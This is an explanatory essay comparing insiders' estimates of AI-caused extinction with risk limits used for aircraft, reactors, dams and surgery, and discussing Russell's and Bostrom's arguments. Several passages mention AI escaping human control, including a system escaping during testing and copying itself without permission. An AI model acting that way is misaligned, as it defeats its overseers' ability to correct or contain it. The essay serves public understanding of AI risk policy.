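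Starr had only four data points for involuntary risk: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards and placed that point arbitrarily. Without that point, risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, so a tenfold gain in benefit would allow a millionfold increase in risk. The new curves for voluntary and involuntary risk also crossed, so the ratio between them was no longer fixed at 1,000.

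The benefits were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would fall without it. Otway and Cohen got only about $100 from the electricity industry's output. Under Starr's cubic rule, that tenfold difference changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold.

Starr had also found the cubic pattern in miners' wages and accident rates. But miners would earn something even for safe work. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for this, the relationship became roughly linear. They also cite another analysis, based on data from more mining industries and states, which gave no justification for any general relationship. They conclude that a simple mathematical law linking benefits to acceptable risk is unlikely to exist, though they note that Starr had properly qualified his results.

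Otway and Cohen's objections to Starr's method itself matter more for AI. Accident records show how many people died, but not how dangerous people thought an activity was or why they chose it. Car use spread as the death rate from driving fell, and Starr took this to reflect a judgement about acceptable risk. Otway and Cohen point out that real incomes roughly quadrupled while car use grew about sevenfold, so cars may have spread because more people could afford them. Likewise, people's use of AI systems today shows that they find them useful, but not that they have considered the risk of extinction and accepted it.

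People did not always choose the risks they faced. Starr found that the risk from the Vietnam War, averaged over society, was close to the risk from disease. But the government drafted many of the soldiers, so their deaths are poor evidence of what risk they would have accepted.

Death rates can also change without any change in what people accept. The US death rate from accidental poisoning rose about fourteenfold between 1979 and the early 2020s, mainly because of opioids, but this does not show that Americans' acceptance of the risk rose as much. A low death rate may also reflect fear. The Adam Smith Institute's *Risky Business* attributes a fall of about two-thirds in British child road deaths since 1922 to parents keeping their children indoors because they thought the streets were too dangerous.

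### What people say when asked

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tried a more direct method by asking 76 people about 30 activities and technologies. The participants were all members of the Oregon League of Women Voters or their husbands. One group rated the risks and another the benefits. Everyone then judged whether each activity was too risky, acceptable or safer than necessary, and by what factor its risk should change.

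Participants considered about half of the risks too high. This is a problem for Starr's approach, which assumes that society has reached an acceptable balance between risk and benefit. But the study also gave his theory some support, because participants would accept somewhat more risk from activities with larger benefits. The correlation was fairly weak, at 0.42 in one group and 0.31 in the other.

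Participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, which fell into two broad groups, dread and unfamiliarity. Dreaded risks feel frightening, are likely to be fatal and could kill many people at once. Unfamiliar risks are new, delayed or poorly understood, and people do not choose them. An AI catastrophe would probably score high on both, although the study did not ask about one.

*Rating the Risks*, a follow-up by members of the same team, found that experts and the public meant different things by "risk". Experts' ratings closely tracked the number of deaths in an average year. Ratings by the League members and a group of students also reflected dread, the chance that an accident would be fatal, and how many people might die in a disastrous year. Nearly 40% of respondents thought nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people in such a year, while an official study put the worst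 credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. The public may have overestimated the toll, but it makes sense to consider the worst case as well as the average. A rating based only on the average year would give no weight to an AI catastrophe that had not happened yet.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans. The ranking of risks had changed little, and dread had become more important. But the link between benefits and acceptable risk had disappeared. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item on the list, yet on average they wanted almost no reduction in that risk. Both studies' samples are too small to establish a general rule for how much risk a given benefit justifies.

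Participants also thought driving should be about five to eight times safer. Applied to the 2023 death rate, that would mean 15 to 26 micromorts a year instead of 122, though participants were judging the risk as they perceived it. Anyone who argues that people should accept the same risk from AI because they accept it from driving has to explain why the standard should be the current death rate rather than the lower one people say they want.

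### Advice on comparing unrelated risks

In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual to help managers of chemical plants explain risks to people living nearby. They sorted risk comparisons into five ranks by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. The top rank contains comparisons of a risk with the same risk at an earlier time, with a regulatory standard, or with a different estimate of it. Comparisons with unrelated risks such as driving and smoking are in the bottom rank, and they warned that these would rarely be acceptable. A family living beside a plant did not choose its emissions, so they may feel that a manager who brings up smoking is dismissing their concerns.

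Emilie Roth and colleagues tested the manual's advice in 1990 by asking people to rate fourteen comparisons about a chemical plant. They found no correlation between these ratings and the manual's ranking. The result is a serious criticism of the manual as a guide to public reactions, but people can like a comparison that misleads them. Comparing AI with driving still leaves out who chose the risk and whether the deaths would happen at once.

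### The same risk for each person

If each American faced 122 micromorts a year from road crashes and another 122 from a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the world at once, each risk would cause about 40,900 expected American deaths a year. The table treats road deaths as independent, meaning one person's death does not affect another's chance of dying.

| In the United States | Road deaths | Global catastrophe |
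|---|---|---|
| Risk per person per year | 122 micromorts | 122 micromorts |
| Expected deaths per year | 40,900 | 40,900 |
| Standard deviation | About 200 | About 3.7 million |
| Chance of no deaths in a year | Practically zero | 99.988% |
| Chance that everyone dies in a year | Practically zero | 0.012%, or 1 in 8,200 |
| Over fifty years | About 2 million deaths | 0.6% chance that everyone dies |

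The standard deviation measures how far the number of deaths in a year typically differs from the average. For N people who each have a probability p of dying, it is √(Np(1 − p)) if the deaths are independent and N√(p(1 − p)) if everyone dies together. The second is √N times the first, or about 18,300 times for a population of 335 million. Road deaths are not fully independent, because weather and traffic laws affect many drivers at once, but almost everyone survives even in a bad year.

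When the number of deaths is predictable, hospitals and insurers can prepare, and officials can see whether a new safety rule reduces it. The catastrophe would probably provide no such feedback. There would be a 99.4% chance of fifty years without a death, and during that time AI would look safer than lightning in the mortality statistics. Society could not rely on the trial and error that Starr described, because there would be no deaths to learn from before the catastrophe.

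After a road death, other people can raise the victim's children and continue the victim's work, but extinction would leave nobody to do either. Micromorts, like expected deaths, leave out future generations.

The reply is that each person's chance of dying is still the same, so someone who cares only about her own survival has no reason to fear the catastrophe more than the roads. Some economists also think governments worry too much about rare disasters. Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue in *Risk within Reason* (1990) that society overreacts to unlikely but vivid dangers and to frontier technologies whose risks are hard to estimate, while doing too little about cars and diet. Linnerooth-Bayer observes in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (1993) that most people who die prematurely do not die in a collective disaster.

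One argument for preferring shared disasters is that they are fairer. Suppose two people must choose between a coin toss that kills both or neither and one that kills exactly one of them. Each has a 50% chance of dying either way, but the first toss treats them equally whatever happens. Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that preferring to spread risks fairly can conflict with wanting to avoid large disasters. The fairness argument has some force for two strangers, but it is much weaker when the second toss would leave someone alive to care for the other's children.

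The reply is correct about a person's own death, but most people also care what happens to their families. When a parent dies in a crash, the children usually survive, whereas a global catastrophe would kill them too. Even a parent with no concern for distant generations therefore has a reason to want a stricter limit on the risk of catastrophe. A regulator who limited only individual risk, and set the limit at the current risk of dying on American roads, would allow a 1 in 8,200 chance of extinction every year, about 12,000 times Russell's limit.

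## AI insiders' estimates against the limits of other industries

Governments set much stricter risk limits for aircraft, power plants and buildings than drivers seem to accept on the road. Many people who build or study advanced AI put the chance that it causes a catastrophe at 10% or more. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Stuart Russell compares such estimates with the limit for a nuclear meltdown and concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The factor depends on how he compares a one-off risk with a yearly one, but AI would exceed the limit on almost any estimate insiders have given.

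### Limits in other industries

Koessler and colleagues collected the aviation and British nuclear limits in the table. The other limits come from the US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs large dams, from the professional bodies that write American building and bridge standards, and from the Federal Aviation Administration's launch rules.

| Activity | Harm | Limit or target |
|---|---|---|
| US airliners | One kind of failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
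| British nuclear plants, "unacceptable" above | Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year |
| British nuclear plants, "broadly acceptable" below | Death of a member of the public | 1 in a million per plant-year |
| US federal dams | Failure of the dam | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| US federal dams | Expected deaths | 1 per 1,000 years for each dam |
| Ordinary US buildings, excluding earthquakes | Sudden failure that spreads through the structure | 7 in 10 million a year |
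| US highway bridges | Load exceeds the strength of a main part | About 1 in 4,300 over 75 years |
| US rocket launches | Death or serious injury of any one member of the public | 1 in a million per launch |
| US rocket launches | Expected deaths and serious injuries among the public | 1 per 10,000 launches |

The aviation limit began with the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible system failures that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share:

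10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

The implied limit for the whole aircraft is therefore 100 times looser than the famous figure. Under that limit, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year could have up to five crashes a year from system failures.

Engineers calculate a failure rate of one in a billion per hour from parts they can test, because confirming it by flying would take a single aircraft more than 100,000 years in the air. If three backup systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 1 in 1,000³, or one in a billion.

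When engineers find that a structure falls far short of its safety target, they usually repair it at once. In 1978 the structural engineer of the Citicorp Center, a new 59-storey tower in New York, calculated that if the tower's damping system lost power, a storm of a strength expected about once every 16 years could topple it. Welders spent the following weeks strengthening its joints at night. Without power to the damping system, the risk was about 6% a year, roughly six times Hubinger's estimate for AI spread evenly over a decade, but it threatened only one tower and its surroundings.

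### What insiders have said about AI

The table gives the best-known estimates, with the outcome and period each person had in mind. Christiano is a former head of alignment at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun.

| Who | When and where | Outcome | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025, to Axios | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None given |
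| Elon Musk, head of xAI | March 2024, at a conference | AI ends humanity | 10–20% | None given |
| Emmett Shear, briefly head of OpenAI | 2023, on a podcast | "Doom" | 5–50% | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026, on X | All humans killed | More than 10% | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024, on BBC radio | Human extinction | 10–20% | Thirty years |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023, to Australia's ABC | A catastrophic outcome | About 20% | None given |
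| Paul Christiano | April 2023, in an essay | Most humans die | 20% | Ten years after powerful AI |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023, in an essay | Humanity's future irreversibly damaged | 46% | Ten years after powerful AI |
| AI researchers, median | 2023 survey by AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | None given |
| AI experts, median | 2022 forecasting tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 3% | By 2100 |
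| Superforecasters, median | 2022 forecasting tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | By 2100 |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Reported in September 2026 | "Doom" | Much less likely than nuclear holocaust | None given |

The estimates depend heavily on how the outcome is worded. Christiano's estimates, quoted in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* from If Anyone Builds It, more than double when the outcome changes from mass death to a ruined future. The ten-year period they cover begins only when someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Amodei's 25% is not an estimate of extinction, because his phrase could cover many outcomes that leave most people alive.

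Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects to this vagueness. He treats risk as hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability. He argues that the claims define neither the hazard, since "AI" could mean almost anything, nor the outcomes that count as similarly bad. This is a fair complaint about "doom", but Hubinger named an outcome and a date. Hubinger did not, however, describe how present systems would lead to everyone's death, which an engineer would need to know before calculating anything.

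The AI Impacts survey shows how unstable these guesses are. One group of researchers estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI of any kind, and another group estimated the probability of the same outcome from humans' inability to control AI. The median was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second, even though the first event includes the second and so must be at least as likely.

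Many people who give numbers say they are guessing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that Hinton told CNN anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a "wild guess". It also cites an estimate of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Royle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* that Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, would say only that the risk is "not zero". Christiano wrote in 2023 that he might give 33%, 50% or 66% for the same question on different days.

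Some estimates are also unreliably attributed. The interview with Russell includes a p(doom) of 10% attributed to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. But when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Pichai for his p(doom) in June 2025, Pichai called the underlying risk "pretty high" and did not give a number.

### Russell's calculation

Russell made his argument to the journalist Damian Whitworth in late 2025. He started from his meltdown limit of 1 in 10 million a year and set the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times lower, at 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion. He concluded that the risk from AI exceeds that limit by a factor of 100,000 to a million.

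The last step requires a yearly risk from AI, which Russell does not state. Multiplying 1 in 100 million by 100,000 gives 0.1%, as does multiplying 1 in a billion by a million, so he seems to have assumed a risk of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% spread over a century. The table shows how much the result depends on the period over which the risk is spread.

| Risk from AI | Yearly risk | Multiple of 1 in 100 million | Multiple of 1 in a billion |
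|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 (superforecasters) | 0.005% | 4,900 | 49,000 |
| 10% over a century | 0.105% | 105,000 | 1 million |
| 10% over ten years | 1.05% | 1 million | 10.5 million |
| 10% in a single year | 10% | 10 million | 100 million |

Russell has since used larger factors. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports that Russell compared 1 in 10 with 1 in 100 million in Munich and got 10 million. That treats the whole 10% as one year's risk. Mint reports that he gave a factor of "10 to 50 million" in New Delhi in February 2026. This range fits estimates of 10% to 50% divided by the same limit. It doesn't fit the nuclear limit he cited in that talk, which is ten times looser, or the 60% to 70% that he said some engineers at AI companies had given him.

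Russell judges extinction to be 10 to 100 times worse than a meltdown, which is lenient towards AI. Suppose a meltdown kills 4,000 people, the toll that a UN-backed group predicted for those most exposed to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. At 1 in 10 million a year for each of the world's roughly 440 reactors, meltdowns would cause about 0.18 expected deaths a year. An extinction risk of 1 in 100 million a year would cause about 82. The extinction limit would have to be about 1 in 47 billion a year to match the meltdown figure.

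Russell has also suggested a stricter limit, telling Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable risk of extinction would presumably be "zero". His interviewer pointed out that countries build weapons without demanding a zero risk of destroying whole nations, and Russell agreed. No test could show that a risk is exactly zero, so 1 in 100 million is the more useful proposal.

### A guess beside an engineered limit

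The ratio between Hubinger's estimate and an aircraft designer's figure looks more precise than it is. The designer's figure comes from tests of the parts and a model of how they fail together, whereas Hubinger's is a personal judgement about a technology that does not exist yet.

Subjective probabilities are still useful in other fields. A particular company can go bankrupt only once or twice, so investors can't calculate the risk from its past failures, but they estimate it and the company's share price reflects their judgement. Investors who misjudge the risk lose money, which gives them a reason to be careful, whereas people who give p(doom) figures face no similar penalty.

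Russell told Handelsblatt that the companies' figures are the chance of extinction if they succeed in building AI that at least matches humans at everything. He guessed that the necessary breakthroughs had only a 25% chance of arriving before investors lost patience. On that guess, a 10% risk given success would be 2.5% overall, at least until the next wave of investment. This correction does not apply to Hubinger's estimate, which already covers what will happen within a decade.

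Industry limits apply to each flight-hour or plant, since other aircraft and plants can keep operating after one crash or meltdown. But a limit on extinction risk has to cover all developers together. If ten companies shared a limit of 1 in 100 million a year equally, each could impose a risk of only 1 in a billion a year. Most p(doom) figures are for AI as a whole, so they should be compared with the shared limit.

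Defenders of Russell's comparison can reply that these corrections are small compared with the gap between the estimates and his limits. Even if a 10% estimate is ten times too high, there is only a 25% chance that anyone builds such AI, and the remaining risk is spread over a century, the risk is about 1 in 40,000 a year. That is still 2,500 times Russell's looser limit for extinction.

LeCun's comparison does not by itself bring the risk below Russell's limit either. If AI doom were 1,000 times less likely than Hellman's estimate of 1% a year for nuclear war, the risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year, which is still 1,000 times Russell's limit. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would choose a far smaller number, and converting the estimates to the same units cannot settle that disagreement. But Russell wants AI to follow the same rule as aviation, where the manufacturer has to show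 that its aircraft meets the limit, so an uncertain estimate counts against approval.

### Design targets and accident records

Industries do not always achieve the safety they promise. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended in 1999 that severe core damage, meaning a meltdown or something close to it, should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation at existing reactors. Its target for new reactors was once in 100,000 years.

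Commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years. Five suffered severe core damage in the best-known accidents: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is about one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years, or one accident per 6,700 if Fukushima counts as a single accident. Including damage at several early and experimental plants would raise the rate.

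This record does not clearly conflict with a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, 20,000 reactor-years would produce two accidents on average, and the chance of three or more would be about 32%. At Russell's figure of 1 in 10 million, that chance would be about 1 in 750 million. The designers of some new reactors calculate rates well below 1 in a million, but the industry as a whole has never come close to Russell's figure.

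If his argument started from the official target for new reactors instead, the acceptable risk of extinction would be 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million a year. A 10% risk over ten years, or about 1% a year, would be 10,000 to 100,000 times that limit.

NASA's managers underestimated the risk of losing a Space Shuttle by a factor of nearly 1,500. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, found that managers put the chance at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

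Aviation has a far better record, but its calculations can also fail when an assumption is wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing's safety analysis had underestimated how dangerous that malfunction could be.

A sceptic could use these records to challenge Russell's comparison, but they close the gap only if every correction in the previous section goes in AI's favour. If society has lived with core damage at a rate of 1 in 4,000 reactor-years, Russell's tenfold step gives an extinction limit of 1 in 40,000 a year, which equals the AI risk left after all those corrections. Hubinger's estimate would still be about 400 times this limit.

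It also assumes that the public accepted the level of safety the nuclear industry achieved. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors for nearly two years, and Germany closed its last ones in 2023. People in both countries evidently did not see the accident as within an agreed limit. Accidents also led regulators to tighten the rules. According to NDTV, one AI chief executive told Russell that a Chernobyl-scale disaster was the best case because it would make governments regulate.

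### Missing limits in AI developers' frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable". Most set thresholds for a model's capabilities, which the promise allowed, so outsiders have to guess how much risk a company is willing to impose.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Describing a scenario the company would not accept, for example, would have earned some credit, but the frameworks often used terms like "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. No developer published probability and severity scores for the risks it had modelled.

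The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting a risk limit.

Stelling and colleagues judged companies' written frameworks rather than their practices, so a careful company with a short document could score badly. Their organisation, SaferAI, had also helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. They assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, so its score may be out of date. Still, an undisclosed risk tolerance would do little for the public, who could not object to it or check whether the company kept to it.

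An explicit limit would also make it easier to see when a company relaxes its standards. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but the final version removed them. By then the company had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk limits but use them mainly to choose capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base release decisions on. For example, a company might accept a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance that its model enables a biological attack. If the company expects ten groups a year to attempt one, the model must not raise each group's chance of success by more than about 1 in a million. Staff would then work out which model abilities would help that much and require stronger safeguards once a model has them.

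One objection is that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Fouchier calculated that one infection would spread every 33 billion years, which shows how low an estimate can be when a researcher chooses the factors for his own laboratory. Independent reviewers would help, but they lack the same data. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators, not companies, have the most legitimate claim to set the limits. That seems right, since the people at risk can vote out a government but have no say in a company's policy.

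General-purpose AI also makes it harder to define a safe product. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk management normally starts with a system's intended use and operating conditions, but an advanced AI model has countless uses, including ones its developer did not foresee. Russell told Handelsblatt that safety is easier to define for an aircraft, which should not touch the ground unless the pilot wants it to. For AI, he proposes specifying acts it must never commit, such as copying itself without permission, impersonating a person or advising terrorists on biological weapons.

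An advantage of these rules is that an inspector can check for violations. But passing the tests would not quantify the risk of extinction.

### The public debate of September 2026

Most people had never heard of p(doom) until Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He wrote that both companies were acting irresponsibly and "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Hubinger then backed him publicly, put his own p(doom) at more than 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

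Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety saying before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. It added that inside an AI company, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. That explains why researchers use such numbers so casually, but it is not reassuring. An aviation regulator would not approve an aircraft whose maker was that uncertain, and passengers could choose not to fly, whereas people cannot opt out of the risk from AI.

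Some people suspected marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. Benthall also noted the timing. Russell rejected this explanation in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*. He noted that Sam Altman had warned of extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and that in 1951, when there were no technology companies to promote, Alan Turing had expected machines to take control. Admitting that a company has no plan for controlling its main product would also be an odd way to attract investors. This shows that many of the people who give such figures probably believe them, but it doesn't show that 10% is accurate.

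Others took the warnings seriously without adopting a number. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had announced in the summer, just after winning a Fields Medal, that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute because he did not know how worried to be, and reported that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not considered extreme. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that month, wrote that he expected humanity to lose control permanently if anyone built superintelligence without more reliable ways of making it do what people intend.

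Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, while Amodei called for companies and governments to slow development down. Russell compared Amodei's idea to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted companies to be required to demonstrate that their systems had the necessary safety properties before going further, as makers of aircraft and medicines are. He thought that Amodei's essay also recognised this need. Slowing down could give researchers time to develop such a demonstration, but without a required level of safety, nobody could say when a company should be allowed to proceed.

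## Risky surgery as a model for building superintelligence

Safety limits for aircraft and reactors account for the harm a technology might do, but not for what people would lose without it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), focuses on that loss. Everyone alive today will die, most within a few decades, and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Bostrom finds that launching it could lengthen people's lives on average even if doing so were very likely to kill everyone.

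Bostrom had done as much as anyone to make extinction from AI a serious subject, notably in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His paper came as "a bit of a shock" to people who knew that work, according to Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*

### From Russian roulette to the operating table

Russell and other critics compare the race to superintelligence with Russian roulette, which people can decline to play without being harmed. Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who expects to live for several more months. Bypass surgery might kill the patient, but success would bring many more years in better health. Because refusing surgery is also dangerous, the patient can sensibly accept a risk that would be absurd in a game.

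The analogy fits old and gravely ill people best. Bostrom estimates that the average person has about 40 years left to live, so most people could wait for the surgery to become safer. He takes this into account, and most of his paper is about how long to wait.

### The break-even calculation

Break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which an action's expected benefits equal its expected losses, under stated assumptions. Bostrom first calculates it for a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it:

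- World life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so the average person has roughly 40 years left.
- If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, each person's chance of dying would be about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years.
- If the launch kills everyone with probability x, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 years.
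- That exceeds 40 years if x is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33%. Hubinger's figure of 10% would break even if a successful launch added about four and a half years. A one-off risk of 1 in 100 million, the number Russell uses as a yearly limit, would break even if AI lengthened each life by 13 seconds. So someone who doubts the 1,400 years can still find that launching at a 10% risk raises life expectancy.

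The break-even risk is a poor target because it is the point at which the gamble stops being worthwhile on average. A patient who would live six months without surgery and ten years after a successful operation has a break-even risk of 95%. About 2% of American bypass patients die during or soon after the operation, and a surgeon who lost half of them could not defend that result by saying it was below 95%.

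### Waiting for a safer operation

In the fuller models, safety research reduces the risk while people wait, but some of them die before the launch. If the risk is now 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a year's delay cuts the risk by five percentage points. In the model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but half of those who die would have died in the launch anyway. Waiting is clearly better at first, but its advantage shrinks as the risk falls.

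The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to this level:

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the launch risk falls, about 0.105 if it drops by a tenth each year. The result is 18.6%, and a risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall to that level. If the risk starts below 18.6%, launching at once is optimal in the model.

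Bostrom then adds three complications. The first is discounting, which gives less weight to later years. At 3% a year, a year of life 23 years away counts about half as much as one now. Second, life might be better after a successful launch. Third, people may value each additional year less than the one before. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even though the average number of years would stay the same. With the figure for this decline that Bostrom takes from health economics, someone would accept the toss only if winning made their remaining life about two and a half times as long.

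Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The waits come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume that research removes a tenth of the risk each year. The break-even risks follow from the paper's formulas and assume a choice between launching now and never launching.

| Added assumption | Break-even risk | Best wait if risk starts at 20% | Best wait if risk starts at 50% |
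|---|---|---|---|
| None: every year counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

An ordinary discount rate cuts the 97% figure by more than half, though the waits change less. Even with all three complications, someone who starts at 50% would still launch with a 20.6% chance of killing everyone, about twice Hubinger's figure.

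In the simplest model, with a starting risk of 50%, the optimal wait before launch is 3.9 years if safety research halves the risk every year. If research removes only 1% of the risk a year, the model's optimal choice is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay.

The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. To give the average person 40 more years of life, it assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, whatever their age. But Bostrom says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 0.76% of the world's population a year. The rate is this low because most people alive today are young and will die much later. If we use it in the formula instead of 2.5%, the highest risk at which launching is better than waiting falls from 18.6% to about 6%. With a starting risk of 10%, the best choice in the simplest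 model would then be to wait nearly five years instead of launching at once.

Bostrom argues that the old, sick and poor have less to lose and may not survive a long delay, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour launching superintelligence sooner. If a life of about seventy years is already complete, the young have the most to lose and the opposite conclusion follows. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This shows how much they valued their time, but is little evidence of whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives for more of it.

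### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom summarises his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then be ready to pause before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to advance fastest at that point, because researchers could study the actual system and use it to help them.

In one scenario, research reduces the risk by 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then by 25% a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. The risk falls by almost half in the first 16 months. If it starts at 20%, the best pause lasts those 16 months, and the system is launched at a risk of about 10%.

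Speeding up can also be the best choice under the model. Suppose superintelligence would normally take five more years, and safety research would reduce the risk by only 5% a year in the meantime. With a starting risk of 20%, someone who could control the pace would build the system immediately, pause for 16 months, and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

Bostrom also models safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five, so passing once is only weak reassurance, but repeated failures would reveal the most dangerous systems. In the scenario above, if developers do not know the starting risk, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. Testing helps only if developers are willing to act on the results.

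It makes sense that studying the real system would help, but the 70% and 25% figures are assumptions. The models also assume that all the danger comes at launch. If a system could escape while researchers were testing it, building it as fast as possible would bring forward the danger that the pause is meant to reduce. The pause would also come when competition was fiercest. Bostrom says it is unclear which company is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months, so a company that paused for 16 months would be overtaken unless its rivals paused too.

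He would rather a leading developer use up its lead taking precautions than have a government impose a ban, because a ban might become permanent, push the work into military programmes or move it to less careful countries. These are real dangers, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### How medicine accepts high risk

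Doctors accept very high risks for some patients, but they may not operate on the basis of the break-even calculation alone. A competent adult can refuse an operation that would almost certainly save her life. The surgeon's estimate helps the patient decide, and informed consent requires the surgeon to explain the risks and the alternatives.

Researchers also tend to try their most dangerous treatments on people who have run out of safer ones. The first human trials of cancer drugs, for example, usually enrol patients whom standard treatment no longer helps. In American trials of this kind between 1991 and 2002, about 0.5% of participants died from the drugs' toxic effects, and tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in about 11%. Researchers kept the risk of death from treatment far below a typical break-even level even for these patients, who had few options.

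Heart transplants carried a much higher risk. In December 1967 the South African surgeon Christiaan Barnard performed the first one on Louis Washkansky, who was dying of heart failure. Barnard told Washkansky and his wife that the operation had an 80% chance of success. Washkansky died of pneumonia 18 days later. Barnard had no record of human heart transplants to base this estimate on, and he badly wanted to operate. An AI company that estimated the risk of its own launch would have the same conflict of interest.

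Surgeons around the world performed about 100 heart transplants in 1968. The patients' immune systems attacked the new hearts, and the drugs that suppressed this reaction left patients vulnerable to infection. By 1971, 146 of the first 170 recipients (86%) had died. Most teams had stopped by then, and surgeons performed fewer than 20 transplants in 1970.

A few teams continued, including Norman Shumway's at Stanford, which learned to detect rejection early by taking tiny samples of heart tissue. Over about a decade, Stanford's one-year survival rate rose from roughly one in five to two in three. Other hospitals resumed heart transplants in the 1980s, after a better anti-rejection drug became available. About 90% of recipients now survive the first year.

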